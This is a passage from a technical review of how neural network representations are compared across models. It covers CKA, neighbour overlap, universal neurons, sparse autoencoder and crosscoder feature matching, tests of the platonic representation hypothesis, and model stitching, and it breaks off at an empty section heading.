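Van der Wal and colleagues compared how Pythia models of different sizes learn. They tracked each probe's performance throughout training and found an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves of different sizes. Small and large models therefore acquire linguistic information on a similar schedule, but this does not establish that they arrange their representations of the same sentences in the same way.

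Comparisons between makers usually have to allow for differences in size as well. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 language models from several families, using activations at the last token of each of 800 problems across four domains. They report that the models agree more on representations than on reasoning, and that their key comparisons pass permutation tests.

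Wide layers inflate plain CKA, so an average over models of different widths does not show how much of the similarity is real. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used it to compare language models with text embedders, which turn a piece of text into a single vector, often for search. With ten neighbours per word, alignment was consistently higher for common English words than for rare ones.

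Their explanation is that a model trained on many examples of a word can better estimate how that word relates to others. The error in an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a word that is 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the error. Bangachev and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. The score for a pair of models therefore depends on which words the researcher tests, and a low score on rare words may mean that the models learned those words poorly, rather than that they settled on different arrangements.

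Bangachev and colleagues also found that alignment consistently rose when they subtracted each model's average vector and scaled all the vectors to the same length. Part of the apparent difference between models was an offset that did not reflect how inputs relate to each other.

### Single neurons

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which applied linear CKA to 435 pairs of seeds, points out that a high similarity score for a whole layer doesn't identify which features two networks share. The simplest candidates for shared features are individual neurons.

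Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, which approximates a rotation. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

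Only 1.23% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Those that passed were often easy to interpret. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, another activated in medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050.

These low percentages are consistent with the high CKA scores between seeds, because CKA ignores rotations, whereas Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the original neurons match better than rotated ones.

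The threshold also affects the share of neurons that count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the share rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000. At that last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. Over 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

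Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off the universal neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, whereas switching off the non-universal ones had little effect. This would be astonishing if the non-universal group really included all the other neurons, about 95% of the total. A more informative control would switch off equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons in each layer.

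### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for matches in several steps:

1. Take an autoencoder for a layer of each model, and run both models on the same text.
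2. Pair each feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlates best with it.
3. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among their most activating tokens.
4. Remove cases where several features have the same partner.
5. Compare the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in the two models, using RSA and a relative of CCA.
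6. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to estimate chance.

The pairs of models included Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Lan and colleagues found high similarity between middle layers. The random pairings provide a check against chance, but the filtering raised the scores considerably and left only features that already had a plausible partner. The scores therefore describe how the matched features are arranged and do not measure what share of each dictionary has a match. The two models in each of these pairs also came from the same maker.

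Some evidence of convergence comes from models with different architectures. According to *NinaXander* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that most autoencoder features were similar in a transformer and Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. They also found similar structure in the parts of each model that continue a repeated pattern.

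### Two dictionaries for the same model

All such comparisons assume that an autoencoder's features belong to the model under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

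Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this test, and 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

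Many features without a match were still interpretable, though those with matches tended to be easier to interpret. One unmatched feature became active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored highly on an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

If a feature for court citations in one language model has no match in another, the second model may still represent the concept. Its autoencoder may have divided up the activations differently, perhaps by spreading court citations over several broader features. Features can lack matches even within one model, as 58% of the features in one of the Pythia model's dictionaries have no match in the other. Similarly, Li and colleagues' two image classifiers could both represent faces while using different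 numbers of neurons.

The natural control is to train two autoencoders on each model. If 40% of features match between models and 42% match between two autoencoders trained on the same model, the 60% that don't match are almost no evidence that the models differ. A much lower match rate between models than within each model would be better evidence, provided the autoencoders have the same design and size. Both matter, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger autoencoders, and more overlap with an older type than with the newer type they mainly used.

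Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between layers. Lan and colleagues also used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, so their Gemma results need to be checked with autoencoders started from different seeds.

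McCann found that at least 99% of features in the middle layers of one Pythia seed had a similar decoder direction in another seed's dictionary, with an average best cosine above 0.9. But if the two models differ by random rotations, the same feature should have different directions in each. The autoencoders could produce this match if they started with the same weights. Until someone explains it, the 99% figure is poor evidence that the models share features.

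### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to match two. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For each input, the crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs to get one list of active features, from which each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations. Every feature therefore has a decoder direction in each model. If one of these directions is near zero in length, researchers may take the feature to be exclusive to the other model. This makes crosscoders attractive for finding what fine-tuning added to a base model.

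Minder and colleagues warned in 2025 that crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive. The penalty that keeps the list of active features short can produce this error in two ways. In a common version, the penalty for an active feature is proportional to the combined length of its two decoder directions. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length A to the first model and B to the second, and the crosscoder reconstructs these with lengths x and y. Training then minimises:

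(A − x)² + (B − y)² + λ(x + y)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best values are x = A − λ/2 and y = B − λ/2, or zero where these would be negative. With A = 1, B = 0.15 and λ = 0.4, we get x = 0.8 and y = 0, so the crosscoder shows the concept in only one model even though it is present in both.

The other problem is splitting, in which a concept that both models represent appears as two features, each exclusive to one model. This can happen because the penalty doesn't favour a shared feature. It is λ(x + y) for one shared feature and λx + λy, the same amount, for two separate features that are active on the same inputs. One check is to look for pairs of supposedly exclusive features that become active together.

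Crosscoders can also overstate how much two models share. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that the combined list already contains information from both models, so it can reconstruct the second model's activations using what the second encoder supplied, even if the first model contained nothing of the kind. When they used each encoder alone, it generally could not reconstruct the other model's activations, and the two encoders' lists did not match.

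Dhimoila and colleagues separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. Translation means that features extracted from one model can reconstruct another model's activations. Concept consistency means that the same features are active in both models. In their experiments, having one property did not reliably mean having the other. Their method gives each model a separate encoder and penalises differences between their lists of features. They also built a benchmark that scores the two properties separately. In a study with images, people were better at identifying the matching feature when the alignment scored well on the benchmark. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for features from autoencoders trained without alignment.

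### The level at which the first premise holds

The argument from convergence to shared meaning first requires that models align more than chance predicts. There is good evidence that whole layers do so in language models that differ only in seed, once the comparison allows for rotation. The TinyStories models align far more than chance predicts and far more than untrained networks do, but the Python models align barely more than untrained ones. There is good reason to expect some alignment between models from different makers, but raw CKA is a poor measure of how much.

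The evidence for single concepts is more selective. A few neurons recur across seeds, and some autoencoder features have convincing matches in other models. These matches can support a claim about a particular feature, such as the one for commas, but they don't show that two models have the same set of concepts. Failures to match don't show that the sets differ either, because nobody has found a method that divides even one model's activations into the same features each time.

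## The platonic representation hypothesis and the tests of it

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training objectives, data and modalities differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph and a caption of the same event are both shadows of it in this sense. Huh and colleagues think that a network trained on enough photographs or captions ends up modelling the underlying events, specifically how probable they are and which ones occur together.

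The hypothesis claims that capable networks come to resemble each other and that what they have in common is a model of the world. Networks could resemble each other for a different reason, such as having all picked up the habits of people who write captions. The experiments below measure alignment between networks, so they directly test only the first claim.

### Three pressures towards one representation

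Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each task rules out the representations that can't support it. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can manage with one number per input, but if it also has to separate dogs from cats, it needs a second distinction. The more tasks a network must do well, the fewer representations will serve, and predicting text amounts to a great many tasks.
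- **Capacity.** A small network may be unable to express the best representation, so different small networks settle for different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best one and therefore closer to each other.
- **Simplicity.** A larger network also has more ways to compute the same answers, which might drive networks apart. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this bias grows with size.

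The argument from capacity assumes that there is one best representation for large networks to find. The argument from tasks also has a gap, because two representations can support exactly the same tasks even though their distances differ, as the earlier example of a stretched network showed. More tasks can force two networks to hold the same information, but something else, such as the bias towards simplicity or the training method, would have to make their distances match.

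Huh and colleagues don't expect the hypothesis to hold for specialised systems, since a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. They also accept that some convergence may come from the choices of people who build AI, who often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that suit the available chips. They doubt that a caption can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a photograph can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Where images and text carry different information, they expect the shared information to limit how closely the models' representations can align.

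### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with ten neighbours. They rated each model by how many of 19 image-classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The models that solved the most tasks were also the most aligned with each other, while the representations of weaker models varied widely.

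These 78 models differed in design and training data as well as ability. Forty-nine were small networks of one design, each trained on a different collection of images, and some of the collections were synthetic. Others were large transformers trained on natural photographs. If the small networks make up much of the weak group, the strong models may agree partly because they were trained on more similar images.

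In the better-known experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and treated each image and its caption as the same input. For every pair of models, they recorded the highest neighbour overlap between any layer of one and any layer of the other. The overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images with their captions.

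Even so, the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

A perfect score is an unrealistic standard because even two models of the same modality don't reach it. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured this on the same Wikipedia data in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* Two vision models peaked at 0.54, and a language model and a text embedder reached about 0.5, while a recent vision model and a recent language model peaked at 0.14. With careful human-written descriptions in place of Wikipedia captions, vision–language pairs scored above 0.3, more than half of what same-modality pairs achieve. Some of these separately trained pairs even scored higher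 than CLIP and SigLIP 2, two similar models whose image and text halves were trained to match.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how far apart two networks place an orange and Bill Gates. That is a reasonable view of what makes a representation useful. But a statistical model of reality would presumably determine such distances too, and the main evidence for convergence comes from a measure that leaves them out.

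### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the cross-modal experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and calibrated the scores by shuffling. They then correlated each measure's scores with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
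| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations. It is weaker than the platonic hypothesis, because networks that matched on every distance would also match on every neighbour.

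The calibrated results support the claim about neighbours better than the denial about distances. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may also have removed a real trend. The threshold comes from the highest shuffled score across all pairs of layers, and for CKA that score grows with the layers' effective dimension. One pair of layers can therefore set the threshold while a different pair produces the real match.

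Suppose the best real match has a CKA of 0.5, and the chance threshold for that pair of layers is 0.1. Calibrated against that threshold alone, the match scores (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.44. If another pair of layers reaches 0.4 by chance, the threshold for the whole search rises to 0.4 and the calibrated score falls to 0.17. A larger model with a few layers of high effective dimension could therefore lose most of its score, even if it matched the vision model better than a smaller model did.

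Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the first LLaMA family from Meta. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the language model, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. The LLaMA family has only four sizes, so neither correlation is precise. Neither the raw CKA trend nor its disappearance under this calibration is good evidence about whether models converge globally.

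### Agreement on links and agreement on distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that either difference could explain Gröger and colleagues' result. Separating the two requires a measure that covers all the inputs but still ignores distances.

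This comparison uses each network's minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. The procedure for building a tree starts with no links and goes through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant, linking a pair only if no chain of links already connects them. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

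For example, suppose network P places five inputs along a line, with dog at 0, cat at 1, horse at 3, car at 10 and truck at 14. Its tree links dog to cat, cat to horse, horse to car, and car to truck. Network Q has the same layout except that car and truck have swapped places, so its tree links horse to truck instead of car. Three of the four links match, which gives a score of 0.75. The score expected by chance is very low when there are many inputs. Two unrelated trees on 1,024 inputs share about two of their 1,023 links, which gives a score of about 0.002.

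You et al. applied the measure to the same kinds of models and Wikipedia captions, again with 204 model pairs. After calibration, the overlap was above chance for every pair, and it generally rose with model size. They conclude that the agreement about which items are linked extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure.

They then added a demand about distance. Each shared link earns a credit between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its length is in the two networks. If d and e are the two lengths, after putting both networks on a common scale, then:

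Credit = exp( −|ln(d / e)| / τ )

A smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. The table shows how much a link counts if its lengths differ by 10%, and how much of each overlap score remained on average across the 204 pairs.

| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
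| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, and the fall to 5.8% is less dramatic than it looks. If the mismatches, measured as |ln(d / e)|, followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the formula would leave 85%, 37% and 6% of the overlap, close to what You and colleagues found. A mean of 0.17 corresponds to distances that differ by a factor of about 1.2. The figures are therefore compatible with rough, but not precise, agreement about the distances between shared neighbours. Even rough agreement may mean little, because nearest neighbours in wide layers often lie at similar distances anyway.

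The trend with model size is better evidence. Alignment rose less steeply with model size as the tests required distances to match more closely, for both neighbours and spanning trees. Larger models share more links, but there is much less sign that the lengths of those links are converging.

The spanning tree is global in form, but in these data it mostly measures nearest neighbours again, so the claim that links converge globally is weaker than it first appears. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input is still unconnected when the procedure reaches its shortest link. In the example, all three links that P and Q share are nearest-neighbour links, and the networks disagree on the only link between animals and vehicles. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The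 remaining shared links exceeded chance, but their number did not clearly rise with model size. The large share of nearest-neighbour links would also explain why the two overlap scores in You and colleagues' study had a rank correlation of 0.97.

Shi and colleagues also offer a reason why distances might fail to converge. They prove that in a simple linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), the training procedure determines whether two runs agree on distances. Many different encodings allow equally good reconstruction, because the output layer can undo the differences between them. The proof gives a simple example of the gap in the argument from tasks. In another simple model, learners with different training objectives agreed on the order of the distances but not on their values. Larger trained networks don't meet the assumptions of these proofs,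 and some results from those networks contradicted the predictions.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

All these tests use about a thousand inputs, so an input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very close to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found unrelated images among the nearest neighbours in the Wikipedia sample because the sample contained nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption might describe the same model of car from another angle.

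They therefore kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. With DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and OpenLLaMA, an open copy of LLaMA, neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The 15 million items came from a general web collection, so the source changed as well as the size, but overlap also fell sharply when a collection drawn only from Wikipedia grew to a million items. When they instead set k to 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed steady.

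Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure. This would make the overlap between their nearest neighbours fall as the collection grows. Two networks might, for example, group items into the same 100 equally large categories but arrange the items within each category at random. In a collection of 1,100 items, each item shares its category with ten others, so its ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) are the same in both networks and the overlap is 1. With 15 million items, each category has 150,000 members, and the average overlap falls below 0.0001. It returns to 1 if k is raised to 149,999, which covers the rest of the category.

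The same pattern can arise when two networks do share fine structure. Suppose both arrange the items in the same way, except for a small error in where each network places each item. Once the collection is so dense that the ten nearest neighbours lie closer than the typical error, overlap at k = 10 collapses. If k is instead set to 1% of the collection, the neighbourhood keeps the same radius as the collection grows, and the overlap holds steady. Shi and colleagues argue similarly that a fixed k on a larger collection compares the networks at shorter distances, so the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale.

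Whether a fixed k is fair therefore depends on the claim being tested. Identical representations would agree at every k and every density, so a fixed k is fair if the claim is that vision and language models already have the same representation. It is too strict for testing whether they share any structure finer than categories. Two random sets of ten items from 15 million would almost never overlap, so an overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times chance in the small collection. Koepke and colleagues reply that an overlap of about 1% isn't convergence, however unlikely it is by chance. They also found that most of the surviving matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

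Their comparisons within one modality are harder to dismiss. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of about 0.6 at k = 1 as the collection grew to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement is expected within these pairs because the models in each come from the same makers, but overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP also held up much better than overlap between images and text. The error separating two vision models is therefore small enough for them to agree on close neighbours, while the mismatch between images and text is larger.

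Some of the drop in overlap must come from the captions, since a caption that leaves out a car's pose can't help a language model find cars in that pose. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Google model write descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. The longer descriptions raised overlap at every collection size, but overlap still fell as the collection grew.

### What vision and language models share within a category

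Koepke and colleagues looked more closely at ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, again with long machine-written captions. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between two vision models, which served as a realistic ceiling. The agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of that ceiling when measured with linear CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA, here the rank correlation of all pairwise distances.

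Much of the difference arises because CKA gives extra weight to the directions of largest variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions in each model, which account for 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA across modalities rose to 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the smaller directions. Those smaller directions were consistent within each model and similar across two vision models, so they were not just noise. Vision and language models therefore share a broad layout but differ in much of the detail.

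Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions hold most of the neighbour overlap between vision and language models. The language models they tested have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Picking out the same neighbours seems to take many more directions than matching a broad layout, which may need only three.

One of Koepke and colleagues' own results also counts against the idea that only coarse categories are shared. They computed RSA separately within each ImageNet category, such as a single breed of dog. Agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Differences between categories can't account for this agreement, so the models must also share some of the structure within categories.

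### Do better language models still align better?

Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment would continue to rise as models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original Wikipedia captions with 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. They used a straight line fitted to the older models to predict the alignment of the newer ones. When they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, these predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average alignment, and alignment seemed to have levelled off. When they used measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

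The levelling off could mean that language models already share as much with vision models as they ever will, or that the Wikipedia captions contain too little information about the images to reveal further alignment. Herbst and colleagues tested the effect of the captions, using 21 language models and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

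| Captions | Correlation of alignment with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend is clearest for the DOCCI captions and persists when they are drastically shortened, so it seems to depend on whether the text accurately describes the image. Alignment also rose with scores on a science test, but not with scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test for which Huh and colleagues had reported a link in 2024. The newer result makes sense if alignment with vision depends on knowledge of the visible world, which better arithmetic does little to improve.

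These findings can both be true if alignment still rises with capability, but more slowly than before. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models follow the earlier trend, and Herbst and colleagues asked whether more capable models still align better. The 21 models come from only six families, and models from one family tend to behave alike, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 21 independent models.

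Koepke and colleagues also found that with a million Wikipedia items and k = 10, better language models no longer aligned better with vision, though the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. The loss of the trend at k = 10 is more direct evidence against fine-grained convergence than the fall in overlap, because the hypothesis is about a trend. However, the scores in the k = 10 test are so low that they leave little room for a trend to appear.

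### One image, many captions

Every test described so far pairs one image with one caption, although an image can be described in many ways and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this pairing by adding up to 11 generated captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption. Neighbour overlap fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. With 12 images per caption, for example, an image's nearest neighbours will mostly be other images for the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours must be captions for something else. The overlap falls because one side has become denser, so Koepke and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in the measure rather than evidence of disagreement. A version of the measure that adjusts the size of each neighbourhood to the local density stayed stable.

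He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, drew a more favourable conclusion from multiple captions. They averaged the vectors of up to five human-written captions for each image and measured how well a weighted sum of one model's activations predicted the other's. Prediction improved with each caption they added, and also when they averaged over several generated images for one caption. A longer study, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), found that the gains levelled off at about ten captions or seven images.

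Averaging helps because each caption's vector combines meaning shared with the other captions and features peculiar to its wording. If the two parts vary equally and the peculiar features are independent across captions, the correlation between one caption's vector and the shared part is 0.71. It rises to 0.91 for an average of five captions and 0.95 for ten, so further captions add little. He et al. take the result to mean that averaging extracts a common core of meaning. Several captions together also describe more of the image than one does, so part of the gain may come from extra information.

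This result supports alignment but does not answer Koepke and colleagues' criticism. A fitted weighted sum can stretch and shrink directions freely, so it can succeed even when neighbours and distances differ between the two models. The result shows that comparisons using single captions underestimate how much information the models share, but not whether the models arrange that information alike.

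He and colleagues also found that when people chose between two generated images for each caption, the preferred images aligned better with the captions. They see this as agreement on fine distinctions. But people may prefer better-drawn images, and a vision model may represent those more reliably whatever the caption.

The choice of images also affects measured alignment. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* reports that images on which different vision models agree can show up to twice as much alignment with language models as images on which they disagree. A single alignment score for vision and language therefore depends heavily on what the images show and how well the text describes them.

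### Categories, relations or distances

Shared categories have the best support of the three. Vision and language models agree on broad groupings at every collection size tested, and the agreement remains after calibration. This establishes alignment beyond chance across modalities, which supports the first premise of the argument from convergence to shared meaning.

The models also share relations between inputs, but only down to a certain level of detail. They match on which inputs are near each other when "near" means the closest 1% or so, and more capable language models match vision models more closely, at least when the captions are informative. The order within ImageNet categories suggests that the match reflects more than category membership. At much finer detail, the match is slight, and there is no good evidence that it is growing.

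The evidence for convergence on distances is weak, but the question is still open. Spanning trees mostly repeat what nearest neighbours show, and the calibration that removed the trend in CKA may have removed too much. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) provides some evidence for convergence, reporting that most vision and language models can be aligned well without information about which image goes with which caption. The method can use only the internal arrangement of each set of vectors, so the two arrangements must have a good deal in common. But the distances might still match only roughly, and a successful match at one time doesn't establish that they are becoming more alike as models improve.

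## Model stitching: whether one network can use another's representations

Two networks can place the same inputs near each other and still do different things with them. Model stitching tests use more directly. It feeds the activations of one network, the sender, into the later layers of another, the receiver, and checks whether the combination still works. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train two networks separately, then freeze both, so that their weights can no longer change.
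2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the part of the sender before its cut and the part of the receiver after its cut.
3. Join the two parts with a small map. This is usually an affine map, which takes weighted sums of the sender's activations and adds a constant to each.
4. Train only the map, usually so that the combined network gives the right answers on some task.
5. Test the combined network on new inputs and compare it with the receiver on its own.

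The combined network computes g(T(a(x))), where a(x) is the sender's vector for input x, T is the map and g is the receiver's later layers. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error rate minus the receiver's. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images and the combined network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, which here is 92/95, or about 97%.

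### What stitching adds to geometry

The toy networks A and C show how stitching differs from a geometric score. Their CKA is 0.97, although C represents dog and cat identically. Suppose A's later layers name all four inputs. If we stitch C into them, the combined network gets at most two inputs right, because C gives both animals one number and both vehicles another, and no map can separate inputs that share a number. Stitching A into C's later layers loses nothing, because those layers only separate animals from vehicles, and halving A's first number gives exactly the input they normally receive. CKA is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

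Stitching can also succeed where CKA is low. CKA was low between A and its stretched copy, but a stitching map can undo the stretch. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives a similar example, in which appending a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can discard them.

Stitching and kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment to derive a limit on the error after stitching.

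### How powerful the map should be

A map with many layers could solve the whole task itself, as long as the sender's activations still contained enough information to identify what the image showed. It could recognise the dog and give the receiver whatever vector makes it output "dog". The combined network would do very well, but its performance would reveal nothing about what the sender had learned.

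Researchers therefore keep the map simple. It usually applies the same weighted sums at every image position or, in transformers, at every token, so it can't combine information from different places. They also test an untrained sender with random weights. If stitching works equally well, the performance must come from training the map rather than from what the sender learned. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained senders, especially at later layers. When they also retrained the receiver's later layers, the test no longer reliably distinguished trained senders from untrained ones.

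This control is limited because the later layers of a trained sender have already sorted the images into groups. An affine map that is too weak to recognise a dog in raw pixels may still be strong enough to relabel those groups.

### The early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They joined the lower part of one image network to the upper part of another and found that the hybrids were often nearly as accurate as the originals. With early layers, this could work even when the two networks had learned different tasks. For example, early layers from a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects.

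Bansal and colleagues used the method to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representations. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| How the sender differed from the receiver | Result of stitching |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Penalty of up to 3 points |
| Trained without labels, apart from a simple final classifier | Penalty of up to 5 points |
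| Labels said only "animal" or "object" | The first half of the layers worked about as well as the receiver's own |
| Trained on 25,000 images, receiver on 10,000 | More accurate than the receiver alone |
| Wider layers | More accurate than the receiver alone |

The seed result held for several architectures and for networks trained on separate sets of images. In one comparison of networks trained with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

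The results on data and width were less predictable. A network trained on more images might have learned features that a weaker network's later layers couldn't use. Bansal and colleagues concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, reached a similar result across seeds at about the same time. Their worst stitch kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. They also found that successful stitches could have quite different CKA scores.

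### Shared anchors instead of a trained map

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) removed the trained map in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They chose a set of inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor, which depends only on the angle between the two inputs' vectors.

The rotated networks from the start of this reference show why this works. In network A, "cat" is at (5, 0), "kitten" at (5, 5) and "truck" at (−5, 5). With "cat" and "truck" as anchors, "kitten" becomes (0.71, 0). Network B has different coordinates, but "kitten" becomes (0.71, 0) there too. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all the vectors together leaves the new description unchanged, but shifting them all can change it, so the method relies on the vectors being centred.

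Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. They used 300 anchors and about 20,000 words. After the conversion, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, and the average cosine similarity between its two descriptions was 0.86. The ten nearest neighbours overlapped less, with scores that correspond to about five or six shared out of ten.

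Later layers trained to take these similarities as input can work with a new sender without further training. Moschella and colleagues report that such combinations worked across seeds and architectures. There is no trained map that could solve the task itself, which removes one objection to ordinary stitching. However, the receiver has to be trained on relative representations, so this doesn't test whether an ordinary network could use another's activations. The researcher also has to know which anchors correspond. For two languages, for example, the anchors can be translations of the same reviews.

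### Good performance from the wrong layer

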